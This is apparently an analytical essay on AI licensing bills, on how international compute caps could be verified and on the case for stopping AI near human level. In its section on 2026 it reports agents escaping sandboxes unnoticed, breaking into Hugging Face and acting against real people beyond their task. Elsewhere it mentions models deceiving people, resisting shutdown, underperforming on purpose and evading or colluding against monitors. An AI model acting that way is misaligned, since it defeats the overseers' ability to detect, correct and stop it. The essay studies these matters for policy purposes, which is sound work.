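The United States had a form of AI licensing in 2026 before Congress passed any law to create it. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice that a company needs an export licence for a particular product. Law4Startups' *US lifts Anthropic license requirements* reports that the letter barred foreign nationals from using the company's Mythos and Fable models without individual government clearance. Anthropic could not feasibly check every user of a cloud service, so it had to withdraw the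 models until the government dropped the requirement a few weeks later.

An October 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system. LawAI, a legal think tank, objects that the government was using powers written without frontier AI in mind and gave the affected company no due process. It wants Congress to replace these powers with proper legislation as soon as possible.

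Congress has begun to draft national rules for advanced AI. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, reports that its core became the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says that the July version would have required independent audits and incident reports, with stricter duties for larger developers. That version also aimed to prevent a patchwork of state laws. Trahan has since revised the bill so that it would leave stronger state laws in place.

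Two more bills appeared at the start of December, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation system, and would let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
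| What release depends on | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Meeting government safety standards |
| Limits on the pace of progress | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |

The MONITOR Act is the clearest example of a licence, and Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its tests would come before a company used a model internally as well as before it sold one, which matters if the main danger is AI that improves AI. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents appears to be such a case. Under Aguirre's proposal, strict liability would instead depend on the kind of system the developer had built.

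The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require a company to state and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to its models. CAISI could require a set level of human oversight too, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI research.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halt orders would start almost at once. If training methods kept improving sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given level of ability would fall almost fifteenfold in those 18 months. The bill is still a discussion draft, with one Republican supporter.

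Amodei's plan for legislation resembles parts of these bills. It calls for risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a limit on the speed of self-improvement, and slower frontier development generally. In an essay from June 2026, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before anyone may fly them, and said the government should block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

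Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework it published that month, would also require developers to issue regular risk reports and hire at least one independent evaluator. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations (Quartz, 2026). They would be a serious threat to a large company but would do little to deter a start-up with no revenue.

Amodei's plan and all three bills would allow a developer to release a system that was better than people at everything, as long as it met the required standards. None of them sets a limit on how capable an AI system may be, and Amodei would not want one, since he considers stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable.

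### What would turn a licence into a cap

A licensing authority normally asks whether a system is safe enough. To enforce a cap, it would also have to refuse every system above a stated level, however good the evidence of safety. Aguirre's top tier works like this, because no developer can get a licence for a model above his compute caps. But the caps wouldn't stop a developer who reached the same ability with less compute.

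ControlAI's ban on surpassing human intelligence in general tasks sets the ceiling by ability. In principle it would cover the dangerous 10²³ FLOP model, but a developer would need no training licence for a model that small, so the regulator might not learn of it until someone had used it. The regulator would also have to decide what "general tasks" means for a system that proves famous theorems but has poor research judgement. A treaty could use compute thresholds to bring models to the regulator's attention and an ability test to decide which ones to refuse.

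A licence can also work as a cap without specifying a capability level. If the authority demanded proof of human control that no developer could yet supply, it would have to refuse every powerful system. This would amount to a conditional ban, which would work only if the authority didn't relax its demand. Aguirre warns that once a company has spent heavily on building a system, there will be enormous pressure to use it. The authority would therefore find it much easier to refuse before training than after.

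Of the three American bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to allowing a cap. If CAISI rejected every growth limit above zero, that would hold American companies at whatever level they had reached by then, though companies in other countries could keep advancing.

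## Could countries check that others comply?

A country that kept to a cap while a rival secretly broke it would fall behind and be no safer, so every draft agreement depends on countries being able to verify that others comply. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart of MIRI examine three tasks: finding AI chips, confirming that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirming that tests of a model are authentic. They assume that the cheater is a government willing to spend billions of dollars on AI and perhaps billions more on deceiving inspectors. They want checks that make cheating many times harder, for example by making a forbidden run take over a hundred times as long, so that a one-month run would take more than eight years.

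### Finding the chips

Inspectors could use existing technology to begin checking compliance. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, each country has 120 days to gather every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities and submit a list of them. The list gives the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available. The country must update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips stay on the list until the coalition certifies their destruction.

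Inspectors then visit each site, choose chips from the list at random and ask to see them. If 100 of a site's 10,000 listed chips are missing, checking about 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 16 are missing, the same confidence requires checking about 1,700. Between visits, cameras and joint guards at the exits would make it hard to remove chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour.

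New chips are the easiest to track. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, and inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. Scher and colleagues propose halting production of AI chips at any factory that inspectors could not monitor.

Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch had located only 15 per cent of the chips, although it had looked only for large facilities.

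Large data centres are easy to spot because of their cooling equipment and power use. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues also expect intelligence services to find sites of that size, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect real difficulty below 100.

How hard it is to check compliance depends on the limit. A site with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach Aguirre's training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but only three days to reach the 10²⁴ limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Governments could therefore enforce a high limit largely with satellites, but to enforce a low one they would also need sales records, electricity data and informants. A country's police can demand records and question technicians, but that won't reassure a rival that suspects the country's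 government of breaking the limit.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous models come to need less compute. If inspectors track every new chip, governments need to search only once, when the agreement begins. But the chips they miss could become more dangerous with time. If a hidden stock lost a quarter of its chips each year while training methods became three times as efficient, it could still do more than twice as much training after a year. Distributed training adds to the uncertainty because it lets several small sites train one model together. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres.

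Chips could also help to prove where they are. A server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key stored in the hardware. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives after t seconds shows that

distance from the server ≤ c × t ÷ 2,

where c is the speed of light. A reply within two thousandths of a second puts the chip within 300 kilometres, and several servers can narrow the area. But anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart suspect that existing chips could not resist a capable government, and they expect more secure ones to take at least two years.

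### Checking what known chips are doing

Training and inference use the same basic arithmetic, so finding a chip doesn't reveal which one it is doing. Inspectors can always confirm that a chip is switched off, and the agreement would require chips to be switched off whenever other methods gave too little assurance. But switching chips off also stops useful work, such as running existing models, so researchers have looked for ways to check chips that stay on.

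One way to check compliance is to repeat part of a training run. The data centre operator keeps a record of each run, including the code, data, settings and copies of the model saved during training. An inspector picks a stretch of training between two saved copies, runs it again on a separate computer and compares the result with the second copy. If 5 per cent of the stretches in the record are false, checking 60 at random will expose at least one about 95 per cent of the time. Both countries have to trust that the separate computer won't leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

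The records also have to be genuine. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the link between a data centre and the outside world that would store hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short code computed from data, and changing the data changes the code. Inspectors could later replay the declared work and check whether it produced the same hashes.

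The operator must then account for the rest of the chips' time. Suppose the operator of a site with 100,000 H100s can explain 99 per cent of a month's use. The unexplained 1 per cent is 720,000 chip-hours, enough for a run of about 10²⁴ FLOP. An honest operator could easily have a gap that large. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP might have used 1.5 × 10²⁵.

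Scher and Thiergart think limiting the connections between chips is more promising in the near term. Training a model across thousands of chips requires them to exchange large amounts of data continually, while inference on text requires comparatively little. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. They could do this with existing equipment and without seeing any code, though the limits might also block legitimate work with images and video. Better methods of distributed training would weaken the check. The groups would also have to be small, because at the speeds assumed earlier, 128 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months.

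A data centre's power use can also indicate whether it is training AI. Training repeats the same cycle of steps, so the power drawn can rise and fall in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) includes an illustration in which this rhythm is roughly one cycle a second during training and absent during ordinary inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead reports measurements from the electricity supply of a single chip, an Nvidia H200.

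Detecting training on one laboratory chip is much easier than detecting it in a data centre whose owner wants to hide it. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government could disguise training from the sensors used to detect it at a modest cost. They propose that an inspector read the code of an approved job, record the job's power pattern and investigate any later departure from that pattern. The inspector would need to reread the code after every major change.

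### Limits built into the chips

Aguirre wants much of the checking to be built into the hardware. Keep the Future Human describes a scheme in which each chip holds a secret key and works only within limits set by a "governor", which could be the manufacturer or a group of governments. The governor would sign the permissions needed for the metering described earlier. The system could require signatures from, for example, three governments out of five, so that no government could grant permission alone. The hardware could also block connections to chips not on an approved list, or limit how fast a model runs.

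With attested training, the hardware would also produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of compute used to train a model. For example, each chip could sign hashes of the code and data, together with a count of its operations. An inspector could add up the counts to check the total against the legal limit, and compare the hashes with those of approved code without reading the company's files. But the proof covers only that model, and can't rule out that the company trained another on chips without this feature.

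Aguirre would introduce the system in stages. Companies would at first file good-faith estimates every quarter and eventually attach an attested total to every output. In the example given in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, any cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote governor. Its hardware would later also report directly to an international agency.

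He argues that AI chips already have the features needed for a first version, and points out that Apple can lock a stolen phone remotely. But under a treaty, a chip's protections would have to withstand its own owner rather than a thief, and that owner might have a well-equipped laboratory and a national budget. AI chipmakers have not tested their chips nearly enough to justify confidence against that kind of opponent.

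Several designs aim to close this gap. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of independent security blocks into each chip, each checking for a valid licence. A new random number in each request would prevent anyone from reusing an old licence. Another design puts a secure processor beside an existing AI chip, inside an enclosure that reveals tampering or destroys the chip if someone tries to open it. The processor could count operations or compare the chip's memory with the operator's declared work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists both the enclosure and a trustworthy processor as future projects.

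The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), on the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, suggests that secure chips could remove the need for central registers, location checks and even human inspections. That might be true once nearly all AI chips were secure. Until then, inspectors would still need a register to find the millions of older chips and modify them.

### Confirming that a test is authentic

A government that tests a rival's model needs to know that it is testing the right model. The developer wants to keep the model's weights secret, and the testers want to keep their questions secret. A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that runs only approved code, could help with all three problems. It computes a hash of the weights and code during the test and signs the result. If the model the developer later uses has the same hash, it is the same model.

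Even a tiny change to a model's weights produces a different hash, and developers often adjust a model between testing and release. Developers would need a tamper-proof record of every change, or the testers would have to start again. In 2024 Nvidia's version of this technology worked only on single chips, and the company had not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks.

Inspectors could instead watch the test alongside the developer's staff, or repeat some of it on the public version of the model. Both are possible now, though a private test leaves more room for deception. None of these methods shows that the test accurately measures what the model can do. An authentic score would still mislead a government if the model had underperformed on purpose.

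### What is ready now

Scher and Thiergart estimate how long each method would take to develop.

| Method | Main use | Time to develop |
|---|---|---|
| Registers and physical counts | Finding chips | Under 1 year |
| Signed replies that show location | Finding chips | 2–4 years |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Preventing large training runs | Under 1 year |
| Power patterns of approved jobs | Detecting undeclared training | Under 2 years |
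| Re-running declared work | Confirming an operator's records | 1–5 years |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Monitoring and limiting use | 2–5 years |
| Trusted execution environment | Confirming which model is under test | 1–4 years |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Finding violations of any kind | Under 1 year |

These estimates date from November 2024, and the time since then shortens the wait only if someone has been doing the work. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on the security features inside chips and still thought those features would take two to five years. A treaty that began soon would have to rely on registers, cameras and people with access to the sites.

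### Checking a ban on research

Developing a research idea may take far less hardware than a training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher, who also co-wrote the proposed agreement, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The agreement would let people keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored, which could be enough for much of the research it bans.

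Using the results of secret research would be harder. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them at greater scale. The largest clusters would be monitored, and inspectors could review the training code there for undeclared methods. A secret team might invent a better method on eight chips but have nowhere to use it without a secret data centre.

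Scher lists 28 ways to support a research ban, although five, such as educating researchers about the rules, are not verification in the usual sense. Scher puts most trust in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect secret projects. Whistleblowers could receive anonymity, money and asylum for their families. An American programme for reporting financial crime pays 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, with an official from the researcher's own country present to prevent abuse.

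Some of the other methods are much weaker. Lie detectors are unreliable, and Scher would use their results only as a reason to investigate further. Several employees could sign statements that their company is obeying the ban. These statements cost little, but a determined government could easily obtain false ones.

Known AI companies are easier to monitor. Auditors could work inside them full time, as government inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Companies could register research plans in advance, and an AI system could read their code and report only suspected violations. Someone would have to make sure the system had access to all the code and that nobody could trick it. Inspectors could also test new models, because an unexplained gain in ability would suggest someone had broken the rules.

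Making the research illegal would discourage most people even before any inspections. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Scher is uncertain how easy it would be to verify a ban. The methods look strong enough to stop a large company from openly continuing its research, but much less reliable against a small team protected by its government.

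Whistleblowers will also become less useful as AI does more of the research. A secret project that runs mostly on copies of a model has few employees who could report it. Inspectors could scan what models read and write for signs of forbidden work, and people would object less to that than to surveillance of researchers. But scanning works only on monitored chips, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the most serious problem for a research ban, as they are for a limit on training.

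### How far the comparison with nuclear inspection goes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared facilities under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments account for their nuclear material, and the agency checks those accounts with inspections, over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. A register of chips, checked by random counts and cameras, would work in much the same way.

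The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles offers a less intrusive model. It allowed thirteen years of inspections outside the gates of former missile factories. Inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile, but they could not enter the factories. Inspectors could guard a data centre in the same way to make sure that no chips left, but they would learn little about what the chips were doing.

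AI chips are harder to police than uranium in several ways. Nuclear material can leave traces in the surrounding environment that inspectors can detect, while an AI chip looks much like any other computer part from a distance. Inspectors can also measure whether uranium is enriched enough for a bomb, but the same chip can run an existing chatbot or train a forbidden model. Once a model exists, its owner can copy it, so confiscating the chips may come too late. The compute needed for a given level of AI ability also keeps falling, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little.

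Aguirre stresses that chips, unlike uranium, can contain locks and meters. If engineers can make those features secure, monitoring chips could eventually become easier than monitoring nuclear material. Until then, judging by the nuclear record, countries would probably depend heavily on their own spies. Intelligence from member states helped the IAEA in the cases of Iran's undeclared enrichment and North Korea's undeclared plutonium.

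### Trade secrets and military sites

Inspectors who could read all of a company's code would need little new technology. But code and model weights are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and they might become some of its government's most sensitive information. Methods that reveal less, such as power measurements, also give less assurance. Re-running computations and using secure processors could in principle give inspectors a yes-or-no answer without exposing the code, but these methods are not ready.

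Scher and colleagues would let inspectors review code and data at the training site, but would log everything they opened and forbid them to take storage devices away. Sensitive facilities could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreigners. Scher and Thiergart also recommend keeping AI data centres away from military bases, so inspectors would have less reason to enter the bases. Armies and intelligence agencies may still refuse any monitoring of their own computers, and some of their data centres exceed 16 H100s but do no AI work. Exempting military and intelligence computers would leave gaps where a rival government would be most suspicious.

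The agreement provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lets its members demand inspections that the host country has no right to refuse, but no member has ever done so.

In the AI version, every challenge inspection needs unanimous approval from an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Barring a country from voting on inspections of its own sites would fix this weakness, but both countries would then have to accept that foreign inspectors could enter one of their military bases with a day's notice.

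## Why stop near human level instead of going on with safeguards?

Governments would need a very good reason to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Supporters of a cap expect that people could not direct AI far more capable than themselves, and that AI near human level would soon help build such AI. Some add that people would lose influence over their own societies even if no AI system disobeyed. Many also fear that nobody could reverse any of this. Some of these claims could be right and others wrong, and not all of them support a limit at human level.

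### Directing something faster and abler

Aguirre makes the fullest argument about control in *Control Inversion*. He defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, set bounds on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that a superintelligence with its own goals would be an opponent that planned better and acted faster than the people trying to restrain it. He sees early signs of this in current models that have strategically deceived people or resisted shutdown.

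Aguirre also argues that control would fail even without conflict. He imagines a chief executive whose company runs fifty times faster than the executive does, so the staff do almost a year's work in what feels to the executive like a week. Even if every employee is loyal, the executive can make only a tiny share of the decisions and hears about most of the others long after they have taken effect.

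A gap in understanding between humans and AI could be as serious as a gap in speed. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks how ants could have aligned humans with their interests. Ants might have asked for food, but they could hardly have written a rule about pesticides or motorways. Conitzer expects that a superintelligence would also have options that human concepts describe poorly, so people would struggle to direct it even if it followed instructions.

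OpenAI now accepts part of this. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the company's warning that, even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Two years earlier, OpenAI's Jason Kwon told a forum in Seoul that models become in many ways more controllable as they become more capable (Bernama, 2024). Both statements could be true. A more capable model follows instructions more accurately, which helps as long as people can still judge whether it has done what they wanted.

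The best argument for going on with safeguards is that people can control a system without approving everything it does. For example, an executive who works much more slowly than the staff could require a signature for large payments and hire auditors who work as fast as the staff. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests limited permissions, automated monitoring and rehearsed emergency procedures. People would still need enough information to notice a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop it.

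Using AI systems to monitor a more capable AI works only if people can trust the monitors. A monitor as capable as the system it watches is just as hard for people to check, and a weaker one may miss things. A set of monitors might still be safe if they had little chance to collude and people could test each one. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks no such arrangement can work, and concludes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that superintelligence is uncontrollable by nature. Aguirre, by contrast, concedes that developers might reach controlled superintelligence through formally verified systems, with mathematically proven properties, if they took extreme care and expanded capability gradually. He adds that this would mean reversing nearly all of their current priorities.

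Philosophers also question whether such a system would seek power. A common argument holds that money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, so almost any capable agent will try to get them. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges attempts to support this argument with mathematics. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, mostly assumes that AI systems will gain substantial power and asks whether people would then lose theirs, which is a separate step. These objections weaken the case for expecting AI systems to rebel, but people would still struggle to oversee systems that work much faster than they do, even if those systems wanted nothing for themselves.

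### What happened in 2026

Operators lost control of several AI systems in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and another of its agents escaped from a training sandbox in September. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents in one of its hacking tests took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task.

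In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to the Chinese outlet ifeng (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the monitor had access to the model's actions but not its written reasoning. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex steps.

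These incidents show that developers can't yet make agents stay within their instructions, even at today's level of ability. None of the systems was better than people at everything, so the incidents leave open whether people could control one that was. In the known cases, people found out what had happened and could still halt the work. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for a time. Supporters of a cap want to preserve that ability to step in. But other cases may have gone unnoticed, and the AISI results suggest that future ones may be harder to spot.

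### AI that does AI research

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre argues that progress will probably run away once AI systems can do AI research as well as human researchers. If so, the last real chance to stop may come at about the point where AI can take over that research. The argument assumes that faster research leads to faster progress, and that a shortage of something else, such as chips or good ideas, won't soon slow it down.

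The best evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators worked at the company for eleven weeks, until the end of October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

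METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, the rate had risen 1.9-fold, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

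METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, while other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check the findings that matter most here. Anthropic said it removed most of METR's best evidence because publishing it could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they relied on the removed evidence. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up are missing, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential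 RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers can therefore see public evidence that progress is faster, but they have to trust METR on why it is faster and whether it is likely to accelerate further.

An earlier disagreement shows why this matters for a cap. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

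Anthropic's policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. If a treaty required developers to stop at such a threshold, the public might not learn for months that a developer had crossed it.

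Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains how much faster the researchers themselves would have to be working. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If better methods used to supply between half and two thirds of it, they would have to arrive 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total without extra compute. Finding a better method also takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

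speed of research = √(labour × compute for experiments).

Speeding up research two- to threefold with the same compute takes four to nine times as much labour. The easiest ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra puts the present figure at about ten, and Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve. If such gains keep compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Other evidence on researchers' output is much less dramatic. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) inferred from Anthropic's code figures that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

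Cotra's calculation holds compute for experiments constant, but a company whose researchers had become much more productive would want to give them more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a slightly different model,

speed of research ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45,

and estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once the extra compute is included. Suppose that research became three times as fast. With constant compute, AI would have had to multiply the researchers' work by 7.4. If compute for experiments had grown fourfold, 2.4 would have been enough.

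The need for chips makes a sudden runaway less likely, because Anthropic can't copy chips the way it can copy a model. It also gives regulators something to limit. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours rules on the compute used for research, which a cap on the size of single training runs would largely miss.

### Losing influence without a rebellion

People could lose influence even if no AI system seizes power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because people vote and choose what to buy, and because these institutions cannot function without human work. Their need for human work is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

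In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. People can buy coffee partly because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living from supplying it, and partly because the customers earn money from their own work. If AI did most of the work, far less money would reach people as wages, and companies would have less reason to sell what people want. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would also depend less on its citizens, and so have less reason to represent them.

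Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice and stop the process. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to one that let faster AI systems decide. The winners could use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, which would make it harder to pass laws protecting human work. Parents and employers might also invest less in skills they expected AI to replace.

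*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) puts the wage part of this into a model. In its basic form, the model implies that

human workers' share of income = (1 − α) × H ÷ (H + A),

where 1 − α is the share that goes to all labour, human or artificial, and H and A are the contributions of human and AI labour to the total. If 1 − α is 60 per cent and people and AI contribute equally, human workers receive 30 per cent of income. If AI contributes ten times as much, they receive a little over 5 per cent.

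People could still be rich in that world if the economy grew enough and they owned shares or received public payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, since people would prosper but have less and less influence over the economy. In the worse case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy until they struggled to meet basic needs. *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI* considers creating superintelligent agents, even aligned ones, a kind of catastrophe because people would lose their autonomy. Readers who care mainly about health and wealth may find relative disempowerment acceptable.

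Jobs may also turn out to be harder to replace than this suggests. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a map of arguments about AI risk, lists 17 speakers who expect automation of routine tasks to move people into work that needs more creativity and judgement. Past automation often did this. But Kulveit and colleagues think general-purpose AI, unlike a calculator, could take over the new tasks too.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a stronger objection. He thinks the story treats people as passive while technology determines what happens. It includes feedback that makes each problem worse but leaves out opposition that would counteract it. Real societies have unions, protests and governments that change course, and people act in advance on what they expect AI to do. He therefore expects conflict and reversals instead of a smooth decline, though he warns that the conflict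 could be very disruptive.

Jedlička is probably right that people would resist. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues describe how that need could disappear. Resistance would therefore be most effective early, while AI still depended on people, which makes the timing of any limit more important.

A cap near human level would still allow much of the gradual loss of human influence, because a company can replace its accountants with AI that is no better than they are but cheaper. The loss could begin even earlier. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks at how people use AI now, argues that workers will probably compete first with people who use AI, and only later with AI agents. Keeping AI as a tool might not help much either. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) questions whether anyone can clearly separate AI that assists workers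 from AI that replaces them, and what bargaining power Amazon's subcontracted workers have. The risk of gradual loss is therefore a stronger argument for limiting how companies and governments use AI than for limiting its abilities.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

If governments set a cap too low, people miss some benefits, but the cap can be raised later. Nobody may be able to lower a cap that was set too high once governments have lost control of AI. For this reason, Aguirre wants humanity as a whole to decide deliberately whether ever to build systems that are more powerful and less like tools. Yampolskiy likewise asks people to choose only a path they can turn back from.

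*Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues from history that when a smarter and better organised group arrives somewhere, it usually rebuilds the place for its own ends, and the people already there cannot undo the result. The comparison assumes that AI would act as a group with its own ends, which Thorstad and others dispute. Copying is a simpler example of an irreversible change, because once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, no government can get them all back.

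The case for stopping depends on how much waiting would reduce the chance of permanent disaster. As a rough example, suppose that AI above human level would bring the same benefit every year for 10,000 years, and that waiting 20 years before building it would cut the chance of permanent disaster by one percentage point. Waiting would lose 20 years of benefit but save, on average, 1 per cent of 10,000 years, or 100 years. If waiting cut the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would save an average of 10 years, and going ahead would be better.

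Supporters of a cap have to show that delaying more advanced AI would make it safer, however terrible an AI disaster would be. A delay could easily do so if researchers spent it learning to control AI. But if secret projects continued while everyone else waited, the delay might achieve nothing or even do harm.

The argument also doesn't identify a level at which to stop. People could have used it in 2023 against anything more capable than GPT-4, and could use it in 2026 against the next small improvement. It gives governments a reason to stop early when they don't know exactly where the danger begins, but they need other evidence to estimate that point.

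### Why not a lower limit?

Much of the evidence suggests that a cap at human level could come too late. Anthropic's research sped up while the best models still fell short of Epoch's staff on every task Epoch tried. AI doesn't have to match people at everything to accelerate AI research, and being very good at code and experiments may be enough if people supply the judgement. If a treaty's limit applied only once AI reached human level in its weakest field, the runaway that Aguirre fears could begin while every model was still legal.

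To deal with this, MIRI's drafts set training limits far below the level MIRI fears, but limits that low also forbid many systems whose dangers people have so far been able to contain. A narrower rule could forbid AI from taking over AI research and allow equally capable systems to do other work. That would fit the self-improvement argument better than a general limit, but it would need the kind of definition that has proved difficult to write for research bans.

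Human level has one real advantage as a stopping point, because an expert can usually follow another expert's reasoning, notice a mistake and take over the job. Being able to take over makes an off-switch much more useful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. A hospital that switched off an AI no better than its own doctors could still treat patients if it had kept enough doctors. If the AI performed operations that no surgeon could, patients might die after it was switched off, so the managers would hesitate to do it.

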